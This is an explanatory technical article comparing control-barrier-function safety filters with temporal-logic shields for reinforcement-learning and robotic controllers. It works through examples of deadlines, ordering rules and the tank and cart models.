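# Barrier-Function Filters and Temporal-Logic Shields: Which Specifications Each Can Enforce

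## Barrier filters, shields and temporal specifications

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It passes the controller's action through if a given rule can still be satisfied afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with another action. Engineers attach such filters to controllers that lack guarantees of their own, such as human operators, hand-tuned software and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward).

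An unsafe action rarely causes harm immediately. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give the example of a car whose steering fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state where no steering can keep it there. So a filter has to rule out states that inevitably lead to forbidden ones, as well as the forbidden states themselves. Control theorists do this with barrier functions, which keep a continuous state (positions, speeds, angles) inside a set. Researchers in formal methods use shields. They compute a shield from a rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, usually using a finite model of the machine and its surroundings.

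### The barrier condition

Most of the barrier literature deals with control-affine systems, whose motion follows the equation

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state and x' is its rate of change. f(x) is the rate of change with no input, u is the control input (a force, a torque, a speed command), and g(x) describes how the input affects the rate of change in the current state. The input bound limits u to a set U, for example the torques the motor can deliver.

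The designer describes the safe set by a smooth function b, with b(x) ≥ 0 inside the set and b(x) < 0 outside, and wants the set to be forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. For systems without an input, Nagumo's 1942 theorem shows that if the gradient of b does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant if and only if b is not decreasing at any boundary point. A filter can use this test directly by not intervening until the state reaches the boundary and then switching to a known safe controller. When Wabersich and colleagues simulated such a filter, the input chattered between extremes near the boundary. Older barrier methods were too restrictive because they did not allow b to decrease anywhere in the set, so the system could never move closer to the boundary.

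The condition now in use lies between these. As Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, formulated it, b is a (control) barrier function if in every state some input u in U achieves

b'(x,u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where b'(x,u) = ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) is the rate at which b changes under u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge b may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. In practice α is often a straight line, α(b) = γb with γ > 0, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes. With that choice b(t) stays at or above b(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. A larger γ makes the filter step in later and harder. It leaves the safe set itself as it was.

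The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. Among all u in U that meet the condition, it chooses the one that minimises ‖u − u_agent‖², the squared distance to the agent's own action. Because the input enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is a linear inequality in u. If linear inequalities also describe U, the problem is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Such programs take little compute, and Ames and colleagues cite controllers built on them that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

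In principle, the barrier condition does not exclude any well-behaved safe set that a controller can keep forward invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states a converse theorem that if a safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of b does not vanish on its boundary, and some control law keeps the set forward invariant, then b satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. The hard part is finding a set that the available inputs can keep invariant.

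### A robot in front of a wall

Suppose a robot on a straight track is d metres from a wall and the input u is its speed towards the wall. Then d' = −u, theavoidance requirement can be encoded with b = d, and the condition reduces to u ≤ γd. With γ = 0.5 per second, the robot can approach at up to 2 m/s when it is four metres from the wall and up to 0.5 m/s when it is one metre away.

Now give the robot momentum. Let v be its speed towards the wall and u its acceleration, with a limit of 2 m/s² either way, so that d' = −v and v' = u. The choice b = d fails here. Its rate of change, −v, does not contain u, so the filter has nothing to adjust, and the set d ≥ 0 includes hopeless states: a robot at 4 m/s needs four metres to stop, and one metre from the wall it will crash whatever the motor does. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues has a remedy. Choose an evading manoeuvre, here full braking,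 and let b be the smallest margin that would occur along it. The stopping distance is v²/4, so for a robot moving towards the wall

b = d − v²/4, and b' = −v − uv/2.

With γ = 1, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 2b/v − 2. Suppose the robot travels at 4 m/s. At twelve metres, every acceleration within the motor's limit is allowed. At eight metres, the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At five metres it has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at four metres it has to brake fully. If the agent requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² at five metres, the quadratic program returns −1.5, the nearest permitted value. With γ = 4, the robot could still hold its speed at that distance.

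A popular shortcut needs no braking manoeuvre. The engineer starts from d and applies the barrier condition twice, first to d, which gives the speed limit v ≤ d (with γ = 1), and then to d − v, which gives u ≤ d − 2v. Five metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the robot would have to brake at 3 m/s², which the motor cannot do. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though the robot could still stop a metre short of the wall. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this conflict between safety constraints and actuator limits. One of their examples is the double integrator, the standard name for this robot model. For linear systems with linear safety limits, they derive tests that certify in advance where the program stays solvable. No comparable method exists for nonlinear systems in general,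 and Wabersich and colleagues list the search for barrier functions under input bounds as an open research question.

### Rules about order and time

A barrier function that depends only on the state enforces one kind of rule, "stay in this set". An operator may also want the robot to scan a badge before it enters the laboratory, or to reach the charger within half a minute. Two logics can express such rules.

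Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies to infinite sequences of steps. At each step, every elementary statement, such as "the robot is at the charger", is either true or false, and temporal operators connect the steps. LTL specifies the order of events but not their durations. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued signals in continuous time. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) describes it as a formalism for time and space constraints on dynamical systems. Its elementary statements are inequalities such as v ≤ 1, and its operators have a time window in seconds. In the examples below, c is the distance to the charger and e is the distance to the exit of a loading bay.

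| Operator | Example in LTL | Example in STL |
|---|---|---|
| always (G) | G ¬wall: the robot never touches the wall | G[0,10] (v ≤ 1): for the first ten seconds the speed stays at or below 1 m/s |
| eventually (F) | F charger: the robot reaches the charger at some point | F[0,30] (c ≤ 0.5): within 30 seconds the robot comes within half a metre of the charger |
| until (U) | ¬lab U badge: the robot scans a badge at some point and stays out of the laboratory before that | (v ≤ 0.5) U[0,20] (e ≤ 0.1): the robot reaches the exit within 20 seconds and crawls until then |

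The operators can be nested, as in G(request → F[0,5] answer), which means that an answer follows every request within five seconds. LTL also has an operator X for "at the next step". A designer can nest X to write a deadline as a number of steps, but the formula gets longer as the deadline does.

STL also has a quantitative interpretation called robustness, which is positive when a signal satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and increases with the margin. For F[0,30] (c ≤ 0.5), robustness is 0.5 minus the robot's smallest distance to the charger during those 30 seconds, so a closest approach of 0.2 metres gives a robustness of 0.3.

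### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens) in 1977 for proofs about computer programs. Alpern and Schneider formally defined both in *Defining Liveness* (1985), and the field still uses their definitions. They treat a property as a set P of infinite sequences of states. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a sequence in P. An observer can therefore detect every violation of a safety property in finite time, but can never detect a violation of a liveness property.

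"The robot never touches the wall" is a safety property, because a single contact violates it permanently. "The robot eventually reaches the charger" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has gone without a visit, it might still go there later. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, since F[0,30] (c ≤ 0.5) is permanently violated once 30 seconds have passed without a visit. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the change to the "liveliness" of time, meaning that time advances whatever the system does, so every execution reaches the deadline. Timed logics have used this result. For example, Ouaknine and Worrell's *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* studies a safety fragment (a restricted set of formulas) of a real-time extension of LTL that covers both invariance and time-bounded response.

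A deadline makes the rule stricter. A robot with a top speed of 2 m/s that is 100 metres from the charger can satisfy the rule without a deadline, but not with a deadline of 30 seconds.

Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. In the badge example, "never in the laboratory before the scan" is safety and "a scan happens at some point" is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the overlap of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S be the set of all sequences whose every finite beginning can be extended into P, which is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside S. Then P is the overlap of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended into it. Either some continuation lies in P, or none does, in which case all continuations fall outside S and so belong to L.

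A filter that intervenes only when a rule is about to become unsatisfiable cannot enforce a liveness property such as "eventually reach the charger." As long as the charger stays reachable, the filter never intervenes, and the agent can put off the visit forever. Alpern and Schneider also observed that safety and liveness call for different proofs. An invariance argument establishes safety, while liveness depends on a well-foundedness argument, roughly a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. A barrier function is an invariance argument for continuous systems. In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues likewise pair safety with barrier functions and liveness with Lyapunov functions, the classical tool for proving that a system settles at a target.

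Still, barrier functions of the state alone cannot enforce every safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two safety properties, "the water level never falls below one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Whether closing the valve now violates the second property depends on when the valve opened, which cannot be determined from the water level and the valve's current position.

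### What a shield is

Shields handle the valve rule by tracking the relevant history. A designer translates the rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events and enters a trap state once the rule is broken. The designer then combines the automaton with a coarse finite model of the environment. An algorithm treats the result as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and computes the winning region, the states from which some strategy still keeps the rule. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a 100-litre tank that must become neither empty nor full and a valve that needs at least three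 time steps between changes. An open valve lets in up to two litres per step. The shield must forbid opening the valve at 95 litres, because the tank could be full before the valve is allowed to close again.

### Three meanings of "expressiveness"

Researchers who call one filter more "expressive" than another may mean that it enforces a wider range of rules, leaves the agent more freedom, or covers a broader class of systems. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it helps to distinguish them.

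In logic, expressiveness usually means the range of rules a method can handle. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, systematically construct time-varying barrier functions for "a certain fragment" of STL. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) claims much wider coverage in its title. Neither phrase specifies how many starting states the resulting filter can handle or how much the engineer has to know about f and g.

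Permissiveness is the share of the winning region, and of the safe actions in it, that a filter leaves open to the agent. Wabersich and colleagues measured something close to this on an inverted pendulum, a two-kilogram mass on a one-metre rod that a motor must keep within 0.3 radians of upright and below 0.6 radians per second. The motor can exert at most 3 newton metres, and gravity exceeds that beyond roughly 0.15 radians, so a pendulum at rest at 0.25 radians is within the limits but can't be kept there. The researchers approximated the full winning region numerically on a grid, which took about a minute on a laptop, and compared it with the safe set of a hand-built quadratic barrier function. Both filters kept the pendulum within its limits, but the barrier's set was notably smaller; by its published coefficients, it ends at about 0.16 radians. Across all the filters tested, those with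 the largest safe sets altered the requested torque least. However, the computation required by the grid method grows very rapidly with the number of state variables.

In the same test, a hypothetical filter that knew all the agent's future requests overrode them only during the first 1.8 seconds. The quadratic program corrects the agent "as little as possible" at each instant, but the total correction can be a good deal larger than necessary.

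A barrier filter's guarantee also depends on its model of the dynamics. The barrier condition contains f and g, so a filter with the wrong model checks the wrong inequality. Suppose the robot starts four metres from the wall at 4 m/s, on the edge of the safe set, and brakes fully, but the floor is wet and it decelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of the modelled 2 m/s². It hits the wall at 2 m/s, unless the designer has built a bound on the model error into the filter. Shields depend on their models in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues require a conservative finite model, one that covers everything the real environment can do. Waga and colleagues drop that requirement and learn the model from the agent's experience during training. Their shield made undesired events significantly rarer in experiments but did not rule them out.

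Learning agents are most interesting where no good model exists at the start, and in those cases the three senses conflict. Wabersich and colleagues treat learned dynamics at length, but for static state constraints, which require the system to stay within a fixed set. The work on barriers for STL instead starts with deadlines and tasks. The open questions are which rules a filter can enforce on a continuous system while its dynamics are still being learned, and how much freedom those rules leave the agent.

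## How a shield enforces an ordering rule

A shield enforces rules about order by keeping track of the relevant past. The idea comes from chip design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to the output of a circuit too complex to verify as a whole, in order to guarantee a few critical properties. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield can check these two rules against the current signals with a truth table. A third rule requires at least one step with both lights red before green passes from one road to the other. To enforce it, the shield has to store information about the previous step, which it does with three automaton states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and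 a fourth for "rule broken".

Bloem and colleagues needed no model of the environment because a traffic light changes as soon as the shield corrects the signal. A water level or a vehicle responds more slowly, so Alshiekh and colleagues added one so that the shield can act in advance.

### From the rule to a list of permitted commands

Their warm-water tank is small enough to follow through every stage. It has the capacity and the rule already familiar from the version by Waga and colleagues: 100 litres, never empty or full, and three steps between valve changes. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody has modelled, and the agent learns when to open the inflow valve so as to save energy. While the valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second. Up to one litre per second flows out at any time. With one step per second, the LTL formula for closing the valve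 is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and a mirror image of it covers opening.

The designer first translates the whole rule into a safety automaton, using standard algorithms. At each step the automaton reads the valve command and whether the level is too low, acceptable or too high. It tracks the valve's position and how many more steps the valve must hold that position (two, one or none), so it has six states plus the trap state.

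The next component is the conservative model of the environment, which is also an automaton. An engineer usually writes it, though some shields learn it from data. For the tank, it contains little more than the flow rates above. The model leaves out the heater because the heater affects the agent's reward but not whether the rule is satisfied, and this keeps the shield small.

The product system has one state for each pair of an automaton state and a model state. Alshiekh and colleagues merged all states in which a rule has been broken into one state, and all states in which the tank has departed from the model into another, which left 602 states.

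They set up a game on this product. In each round, the environment produces any observation the model permits, and the system player then chooses a valve command. The player loses if the rule is ever broken. (A requirement that something recur forever needs a different winning condition.) If the tank does something the model excludes, the player wins, because it only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. So the shield's guarantee would lapse if the tank sprang a leak and lost three litres a second.

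To find the winning region, an algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all states in which the rule is still intact and shrinks it repeatedly:

W_{i+1} = all states g in W_i such that, for every observation, some command leads from g to a state in W_i.

When a pass removes no states, the remaining set is the winning region. This must happen eventually because the number of states is finite.

For the tank, one can do the computation by hand in whole litres, with levels from 1 to 99 acceptable. The first pass removes the states in which the valve has to stay open at 98 or 99 litres, because the level could reach 100 in the next step, and those in which it has to stay closed at 1 litre. The second pass removes the states that could lead to these in one step, for example 96 litres with two more steps of open valve to come. A third pass removes nothing, which leaves the following region:

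| Valve position | Further steps it must hold | Winning levels (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open or closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |

The shield permits a command if every level that might result lies in the winning region. Once opened, the valve lets in up to two litres in the first step and must stay open for two more steps, so the level after the first step must not exceed 95 litres. The valve may therefore open only at 93 litres or below, and by the same reasoning it may close only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds for their shield, which their program synthesised in less than a second.

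### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield placed after the agent can also accept a ranking of commands and execute the highest-ranked one that is safe. The designer then has to decide whether to assign a rejected command a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still produce unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action would risk an unavoidable violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. This guarantee depends on the model. A cruder model allows more environments, so the shield blocks more actions that would be harmless in the real one.

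In the tank simulation, two standard learning algorithms found the optimal policy with and without the shield, but considerably sooner with it. A simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, and never crashed with one. Shielded robots on small grids also tended to learn faster. Part of the reason is that after each correction the agent updates its estimates for both the rejected action and the replacement, and with a ranking of three it updates estimates for up to four actions at once. The grid shields had exact models of their worlds, so these runs provide little evidence of how well a coarse model would do.

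### One barrier function for each automaton state

Each row of the tank table is a set of safe water levels, and the automaton's state determines which row applies. From every state in the winning region, some command keeps the system in the region whatever the tank does. Control theorists call such a set controlled invariant. Barrier functions describe the same kind of set, except that here each point is a pair of a water level and an automaton state. A rule about order or timing on the tank thus becomes a rule about staying inside a set in the product system.

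Barrier functions can express the whole table. If the valve has to hold its position for r more steps, then

b = min(level − 1, 99 − 2r − level) with the valve open,
b = min(level − 1 − r, 99 − level) with the valve closed.

In discrete time, the usual barrier condition is b(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a discrete-time barrier condition gives a safety filter that looks one step ahead. With γ = 1, the condition reduces to b(next) ≥ 0, the test the shield applies.

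For a continuous system with state x, the designer needs one function b_q(x) for each automaton state q except the trap state. As long as the automaton stays in q, some input within the input bound must achieve

b_q'(x,u) ≥ −α(b_q(x)).

When the trajectory triggers a switch from q to another automaton state r, it must be in the safe set for r, so b_r(x) ≥ 0 must hold at the point of the switch. No switch from a safe set may lead to the trap state. At run time, the filter solves the same small optimisation problem as before, using the function for the current automaton state.

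Control theorists have combined automata and barriers for over a decade. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* (2014) used both to verify systems against temporal-logic rules without first building a finite model of the dynamics. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) extended the idea to designing controllers for systems with random disturbances. In this work, the engineer translates the negation of the rule into an automaton, lists the paths on which the rule would fail, and looks for barriers that block them. In *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (2020), each barrier stops the system from moving between the regions of two consecutive automaton transitions, and one such barrier on every path is enough.

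The resulting controllers switch whenever the automaton changes state. *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021) points out that such a policy needs no memory if the system's state includes the automaton state, but depends on history if it includes only the physical state.

### A cart that must visit A before B

The following example shows how much memory can help. A cart has position p and speed v and can brake at up to 1 m/s². Region A lies between p = 6 and p = 7, and region B begins at p = 10. The cart may not enter B before it has visited A. This rule is a pure safety property, since a cart that parks forever at p = 0 satisfies it.

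An engineer without an automaton could play safe and forbid B altogether. The stopping distance is v²/2, so a cart moving towards B would have to satisfy

v²/2 ≤ 10 − p.

At p = 5 and v = 4 the cart needs eight metres to stop and has only five, so this static barrier rejects the state. The ordering rule allows it because, even under full braking, the cart passes through A before it reaches B, and B is no longer forbidden once the cart has visited A. The static barrier would also keep blocking B after the visit to A, so the cart could never carry out a task there.

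With memory, the safety automaton has the states "A unvisited", "A visited" and a trap state. Once the cart has visited A, nothing is forbidden, and any positive constant will do as the barrier function. Before the visit, everything depends on which side of A the cart is on. To the left of A every speed is safe, since the cart cannot reach B without crossing A. To the right of A, a cart moving towards B has to be able to stop in time:

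b = 10 − p − v²/2.

Suppose the cart is at p = 8 and has not visited A. At 1.5 m/s it can stop at p = 9.125 and go back, so the state is winning. At 2.5 m/s it would need 3.125 metres to stop, but B is only 2 metres away. Even with full braking it would enter B at 1.5 m/s, so the state is losing.

The function for "A unvisited" jumps from one formula to another between the two sides of A. No trajectory meets this jump, because the cart cannot cross A while A is unvisited. The jump therefore does no harm, even though the barrier condition requires a rate of change.

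In this version the landing condition holds automatically, because every state is safe after the visit. It no longer holds automatically if there is a wall at p = 20 that the cart must never hit. The barrier function after the visit then has to be 20 − p − v²/2. If the designer keeps a constant to the left of A, the filter accepts p = 5 and v = 6. The cart then enters A at 5.8 m/s or more and needs at least 17 metres to stop but has only 14, so it will hit the wall even though it has followed the ordering rule. Using 20 − p − v²/2 to the left of A as well fixes this. The filter then still accepts p = 5 at 4 m/s, but rejects it at 6 m/s.

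### The differences that remain

Barrier functions combined with an automaton can in principle enforce the same ordering rules as shields. The two methods still differ in how they represent the state, treat time and find the safe set.

Classical shields need a finite number of states. An engineer could build one for the cart by dividing positions and speeds into cells of, say, half a metre by half a metre per second. The cell with positions from 8 to 8.5 and speeds from 1.5 to 2 contains the winning state p = 8, v = 1.5. Near the cell's far corner, the cart needs almost two metres to stop and has little more than 1.5 metres left. A shield that tracks only the cell must therefore treat the whole cell as losing. Halving the cell width in both directions removes the problem at this corner but quadruples the number of cells. With six state variables, halving every width would multiply the number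 by 64. The barrier function uses no cells and evaluates v²/2 directly.

Time steps cause a different error. Suppose the shield checks the cart's position every half second, and the cart is at p = 5.5 with A unvisited and v = 4. At the next check it is at about 7.5. It has crossed A between checks, so the shield still records A as unvisited and treats the cart as about to break the rule. Here the mistake only makes the shield restrict the cart unnecessarily. If A were a forbidden strip, the cart could cross it without the shield detecting the violation. The engineer can avoid both errors by shortening the steps (a quarter of a second is enough at 4 m/s) or by having the model record what the cart passes between checks. A barrier argument in continuous time covers the whole trajectory, although a digital controller that runs the filter also works in steps.

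For a given finite model, solving the game yields the largest safe set. A barrier function only has to describe some safe set that the inputs can keep invariant, and that set may be small. For the cart, b matches the winning region exactly, because full braking is clearly the best evasive manoeuvre. For more complicated systems, engineers search for a suitable function by numerical optimisation, which can fail. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* states that its method is not complete, so a failed search does not prove that the rule is unenforceable. Reachability analysis can also approximate the largest safe set of a continuous system, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

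A barrier filter can also be stricter than a shield inside the same safe set. At p = 8 and v = 1.5, with A unvisited and γ = 1, the barrier condition requires the cart to brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. A shield with a 0.1-second time step would still let the cart accelerate at 1 m/s², because it could stop in time afterwards. A larger γ makes the barrier filter less strict, and with γ = 4 it would also permit that acceleration.

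### Shields without a grid

The need for a grid is not inherent in shielding. Some shields work directly with real numbers, but they need other assumptions in exchange.

In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) replace each inequality in the rule with a true-or-false variable, solve the game for these variables, and translate the answer back into numbers. Treating the variables as unrelated can produce impossible corrections. For example, one rule uses the conditions |μ| < 0.2 and |μ| < 0.02, where μ is the relative error of an engine's air-fuel ratio, and a correction might require the second to hold and the first to fail. Wu and colleagues therefore add one automaton that excludes impossible inputs and another that excludes corrections with no numerical solution. At run time, a linear program picks a value that meets the remaining conditions and stays close to recent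 values. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds for each of 13 sets of rules from applications including cars, drones and insulin dosing.

Wu and colleagues treat the controlled system as a black box, so their shield needs no model of its dynamics. They assume that the shield can overwrite the output immediately, which is reasonable for a valve setting but not for a water level. Their water-tank benchmark therefore uses a rule about the inflow, which must be on for three seconds when the level is below 4 litres and off for three seconds when it is above 93. Someone has to work out these thresholds beforehand, whereas in the work of Alshiekh and colleagues the game computed them from the flow rates.

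*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, by Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, extends the approach to a version of LTL whose basic statements can be inequalities or other formulas about numbers. In one example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the agent responds with a whole number y. Whenever x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step, and whenever x is at least 10, y must not exceed x at the same step. If x goes from 5 to 10, only y = 10 satisfies both conditions, so the shield replaces a y of 11 with 10.

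The method for computing such a shield sorts the infinitely many values of x into finitely many classes, according to which combinations of true and false inequalities the agent can still bring about. The result is an ordinary LTL problem that has a solution exactly when the original does. The method works only if an algorithm can decide a certain class of formulas about the numbers involved. Such algorithms exist for linear arithmetic and for some non-linear arithmetic. On the 13 rule sets of Wu and colleagues, the new shields took 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a numerical correction, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the earlier shields.

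Here too, a more permissive shield takes longer to compute. A shield that follows a single winning strategy sometimes overrides a safe answer only because the strategy would have made different inequalities true. The more permissive shield uses the whole winning region, which avoids many of these interventions. Rodríguez and colleagues also show that a common shortcut in sorting the values of x makes the shield more intrusive, though still correct.

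Neither method by itself models how a robot moves. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) add the dynamics to the formula by stating that if the robot's position plus its action falls in region r, the robot will be in r at the next step. They avoid defining the current position as the previous position plus the previous action, because a formula that can refer to earlier numerical values may describe an unbounded memory. In that case, no algorithm is guaranteed to determine whether the shield can always find a safe action. They prove that whether it can is decidable when the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter to the rule. The designer therefore has to know the safety-relevant part of the dynamics, which must be deterministic.

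Kim and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that crosses unknown terrain with a distance sensor. One rule prevents collisions, and a history rule forbids the robot to repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. To check the history rule, the shield divides places and actions into cells. Without the shield, an agent deliberately deprived of its sensor data collided in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. The collision rule alone cut collisions to zero but raised success only to 40%, because the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the history rule raised success to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the agent's request raised it to 69%. About 1% of runs in each of these last two settings ended in a collision. The researchers attribute these collisions to the robot's partial view and say more sensor beams would prevent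 them. The formal guarantee covers only obstacles that the sensor can detect.

The same experiments show why the advance check matters. With a memory of 100 steps and a fine division of actions, the shield never ran out of permitted actions in 500 test runs, but the check found that it could. The check can also be too strict, since it requires a safe action even in states that a shielded robot would never reach.

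The robot in these tests has no momentum. Each action sets how far it turns and moves in the next step, so looking one step ahead is enough to prevent a collision with a visible obstacle. For the cart, a rule that only excludes p ≥ 10 at the next step would act too late. At p = 8 and 2.5 m/s, the cart is still outside B a tenth of a second later, but it can no longer stop before entering B. The designer would have to include the stopping distance v²/2 in the rule, using the same calculation that produced the barrier function.

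## Time-varying barriers for deadlines and durations

A filter that enforces an ordering rule has to record which events have happened. To enforce a deadline, it also needs a clock, and its safe set shrinks as the deadline approaches.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2019), Lindemann and Dimarogonas showed how to build such shrinking sets for part of STL. Much of the later work on timed barriers starts from their construction.

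### The barrier condition with a clock

A time-varying barrier b(x,t) depends on the state and the time. The safe set at time t, written C(t), contains all states x with b(x,t) ≥ 0. Because C(t) can shrink while the robot stands still, the rate of change of b has an extra term:

b'(x,t,u) = ∇b(x,t)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂b/∂t.

The barrier condition keeps its form. At every time and in every safe state, some input within the input bound must achieve

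b'(x,t,u) ≥ −α(b(x,t)).

While the set shrinks, ∂b/∂t is negative. Near the edge, the robot has to make up for this by moving inwards.

The first example in the 2019 paper is a robot that starts at the origin of a plane and must come close to the point (10, 0). Let D be its distance from that point, in metres. The task is F[5,15] (D ≤ 5), so at some moment between 5 and 15 seconds the robot must be within 5 metres. Every elementary STL statement has a predicate function h, which is non-negative exactly when the statement is true. Here h = 5 − D. Lindemann and Dimarogonas choose the barrier

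b(x,t) = 10 − t/3 − D.

The safe set is a disc around (10, 0) whose radius shrinks from 10 metres to 5 metres over 15 seconds. The robot starts on the disc's edge, where b = 0. At t = 15, b equals 5 − D, which is h. If b is still non-negative, the robot is within 5 metres of (10, 0) and has completed the task.

The slope of the barrier determines how fast the robot has to be. Suppose that it can set its velocity directly (x' = u). The barrier condition then becomes

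D' ≤ α(b) − 1/3.

At the start b is zero, so the distance has to fall by at least a third of a metre per second. A robot that always closes the distance at this minimum rate stays on the edge of the disc and arrives at exactly 15 seconds. Getting ahead of schedule gives the robot some freedom. If it drives towards the target at 1 m/s for three seconds, then D = 7 and b = 2. With α(b) = b, it may then retreat at up to 1.67 m/s.

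### Candidate and valid barriers

Lindemann and Dimarogonas distinguish candidate barriers from valid ones. A barrier is a candidate if, from every state that is safe at the start, some continuous curve stays inside the safe set until the end. The robot may be unable to follow this curve, for example because it is too slow. A candidate is valid if it also meets the barrier condition for the robot's actual dynamics and input bound.

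The shrinking disc is a candidate barrier for any robot. It is valid for a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, but not for one with a top speed of 0.25 m/s, which would fall behind the edge immediately.

A barrier can also fail to be a candidate even though its safe set is never empty. For example, the safe set may consist of two separate rooms, the first of which shrinks to nothing after ten seconds. The second room remains, but a robot that starts in the first cannot reach it without leaving the safe set, so it cannot satisfy the barrier however fast it moves.

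### Rules for always, eventually and until

The example follows a general recipe. If the filter keeps b non-negative, then h is also non-negative whenever b is at most h. The designer therefore only has to decide when b must be at most h. In the table, t₁ and t₂ are the ends of the time window, and t* is a moment the designer picks inside it.

| STL operator | What the barrier must satisfy |
|---|---|
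| always: G[t₁,t₂] (h ≥ 0) | b(x,t) ≤ h(x) for every t from t₁ to t₂ |
| eventually: F[t₁,t₂] (h ≥ 0) | b(x,t*) ≤ h(x) |
| until: (h₁ ≥ 0) U[t₁,t₂] (h₂ ≥ 0) | b₂(x,t*) ≤ h₂(x), and b₁(x,t) ≤ h₁(x) for every t from 0 to t* |

In each case b must also be non-negative at the robot's starting state. An "until" rule needs two barriers, which the filter merges into one by taking a smooth approximation of their minimum.

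For "always", the barrier must also bring the robot into the region before the window opens. In another example from the 2019 paper, the robot must stay within 10 metres of (10, 5) from second 5 to second 15. The barrier is 9 + 11e^(−0.48t) minus the distance to that point, so the permitted distance falls from 20 metres at the start to 10 metres at second 5 and stays below 10 afterwards.

This curve initially falls at 5.3 metres per second. A straight line between the same two values would never fall faster than 2 metres per second. In their later work on groups of robots, Lindemann and Dimarogonas switched to straight lines for this reason. They report that linear barriers take less time to compute and are less likely to push the motors to their limits.

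The later paper also differs on "until". The 2019 version requires b₁ ≤ h₁ only from t₁ onwards, although the same paper's definition of "until" applies from time 0. For example, if a robot must crawl until it reaches the loading bay exit, at some point between 5 and 20 seconds, the 2019 condition would allow the robot to race through the first five seconds. The table gives the later version, which prevents this.

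### What the construction assumes

The 2019 method covers "always", "eventually" and "until" applied to elementary statements, and any conjunction ("and") of such formulas. It does not cover disjunction ("or"), so a designer cannot specify a visit to either of two chargers. It also excludes nested temporal operators, as in "an answer follows every request within five seconds".

The designer has to fix the satisfaction time t* in advance. In the first example, t* = 15 requires a speed of 1/3 m/s, t* = 10 requires 1/2 m/s and t* = 5 requires 1 m/s. The latest time is the easiest to meet if the robot has no other task. But if a second rule requires the robot to be back at the origin from second 12 onwards, the barrier for t* = 15 conflicts with the barrier for that rule, even though the robot could visit the target at second 8 and return in time.

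Fixing t* also makes the filter stricter than the formula. A robot that reaches the target at second 8 has completed the task, but the filter deactivates a barrier only at the end of its window, so it makes the robot return by second 15.

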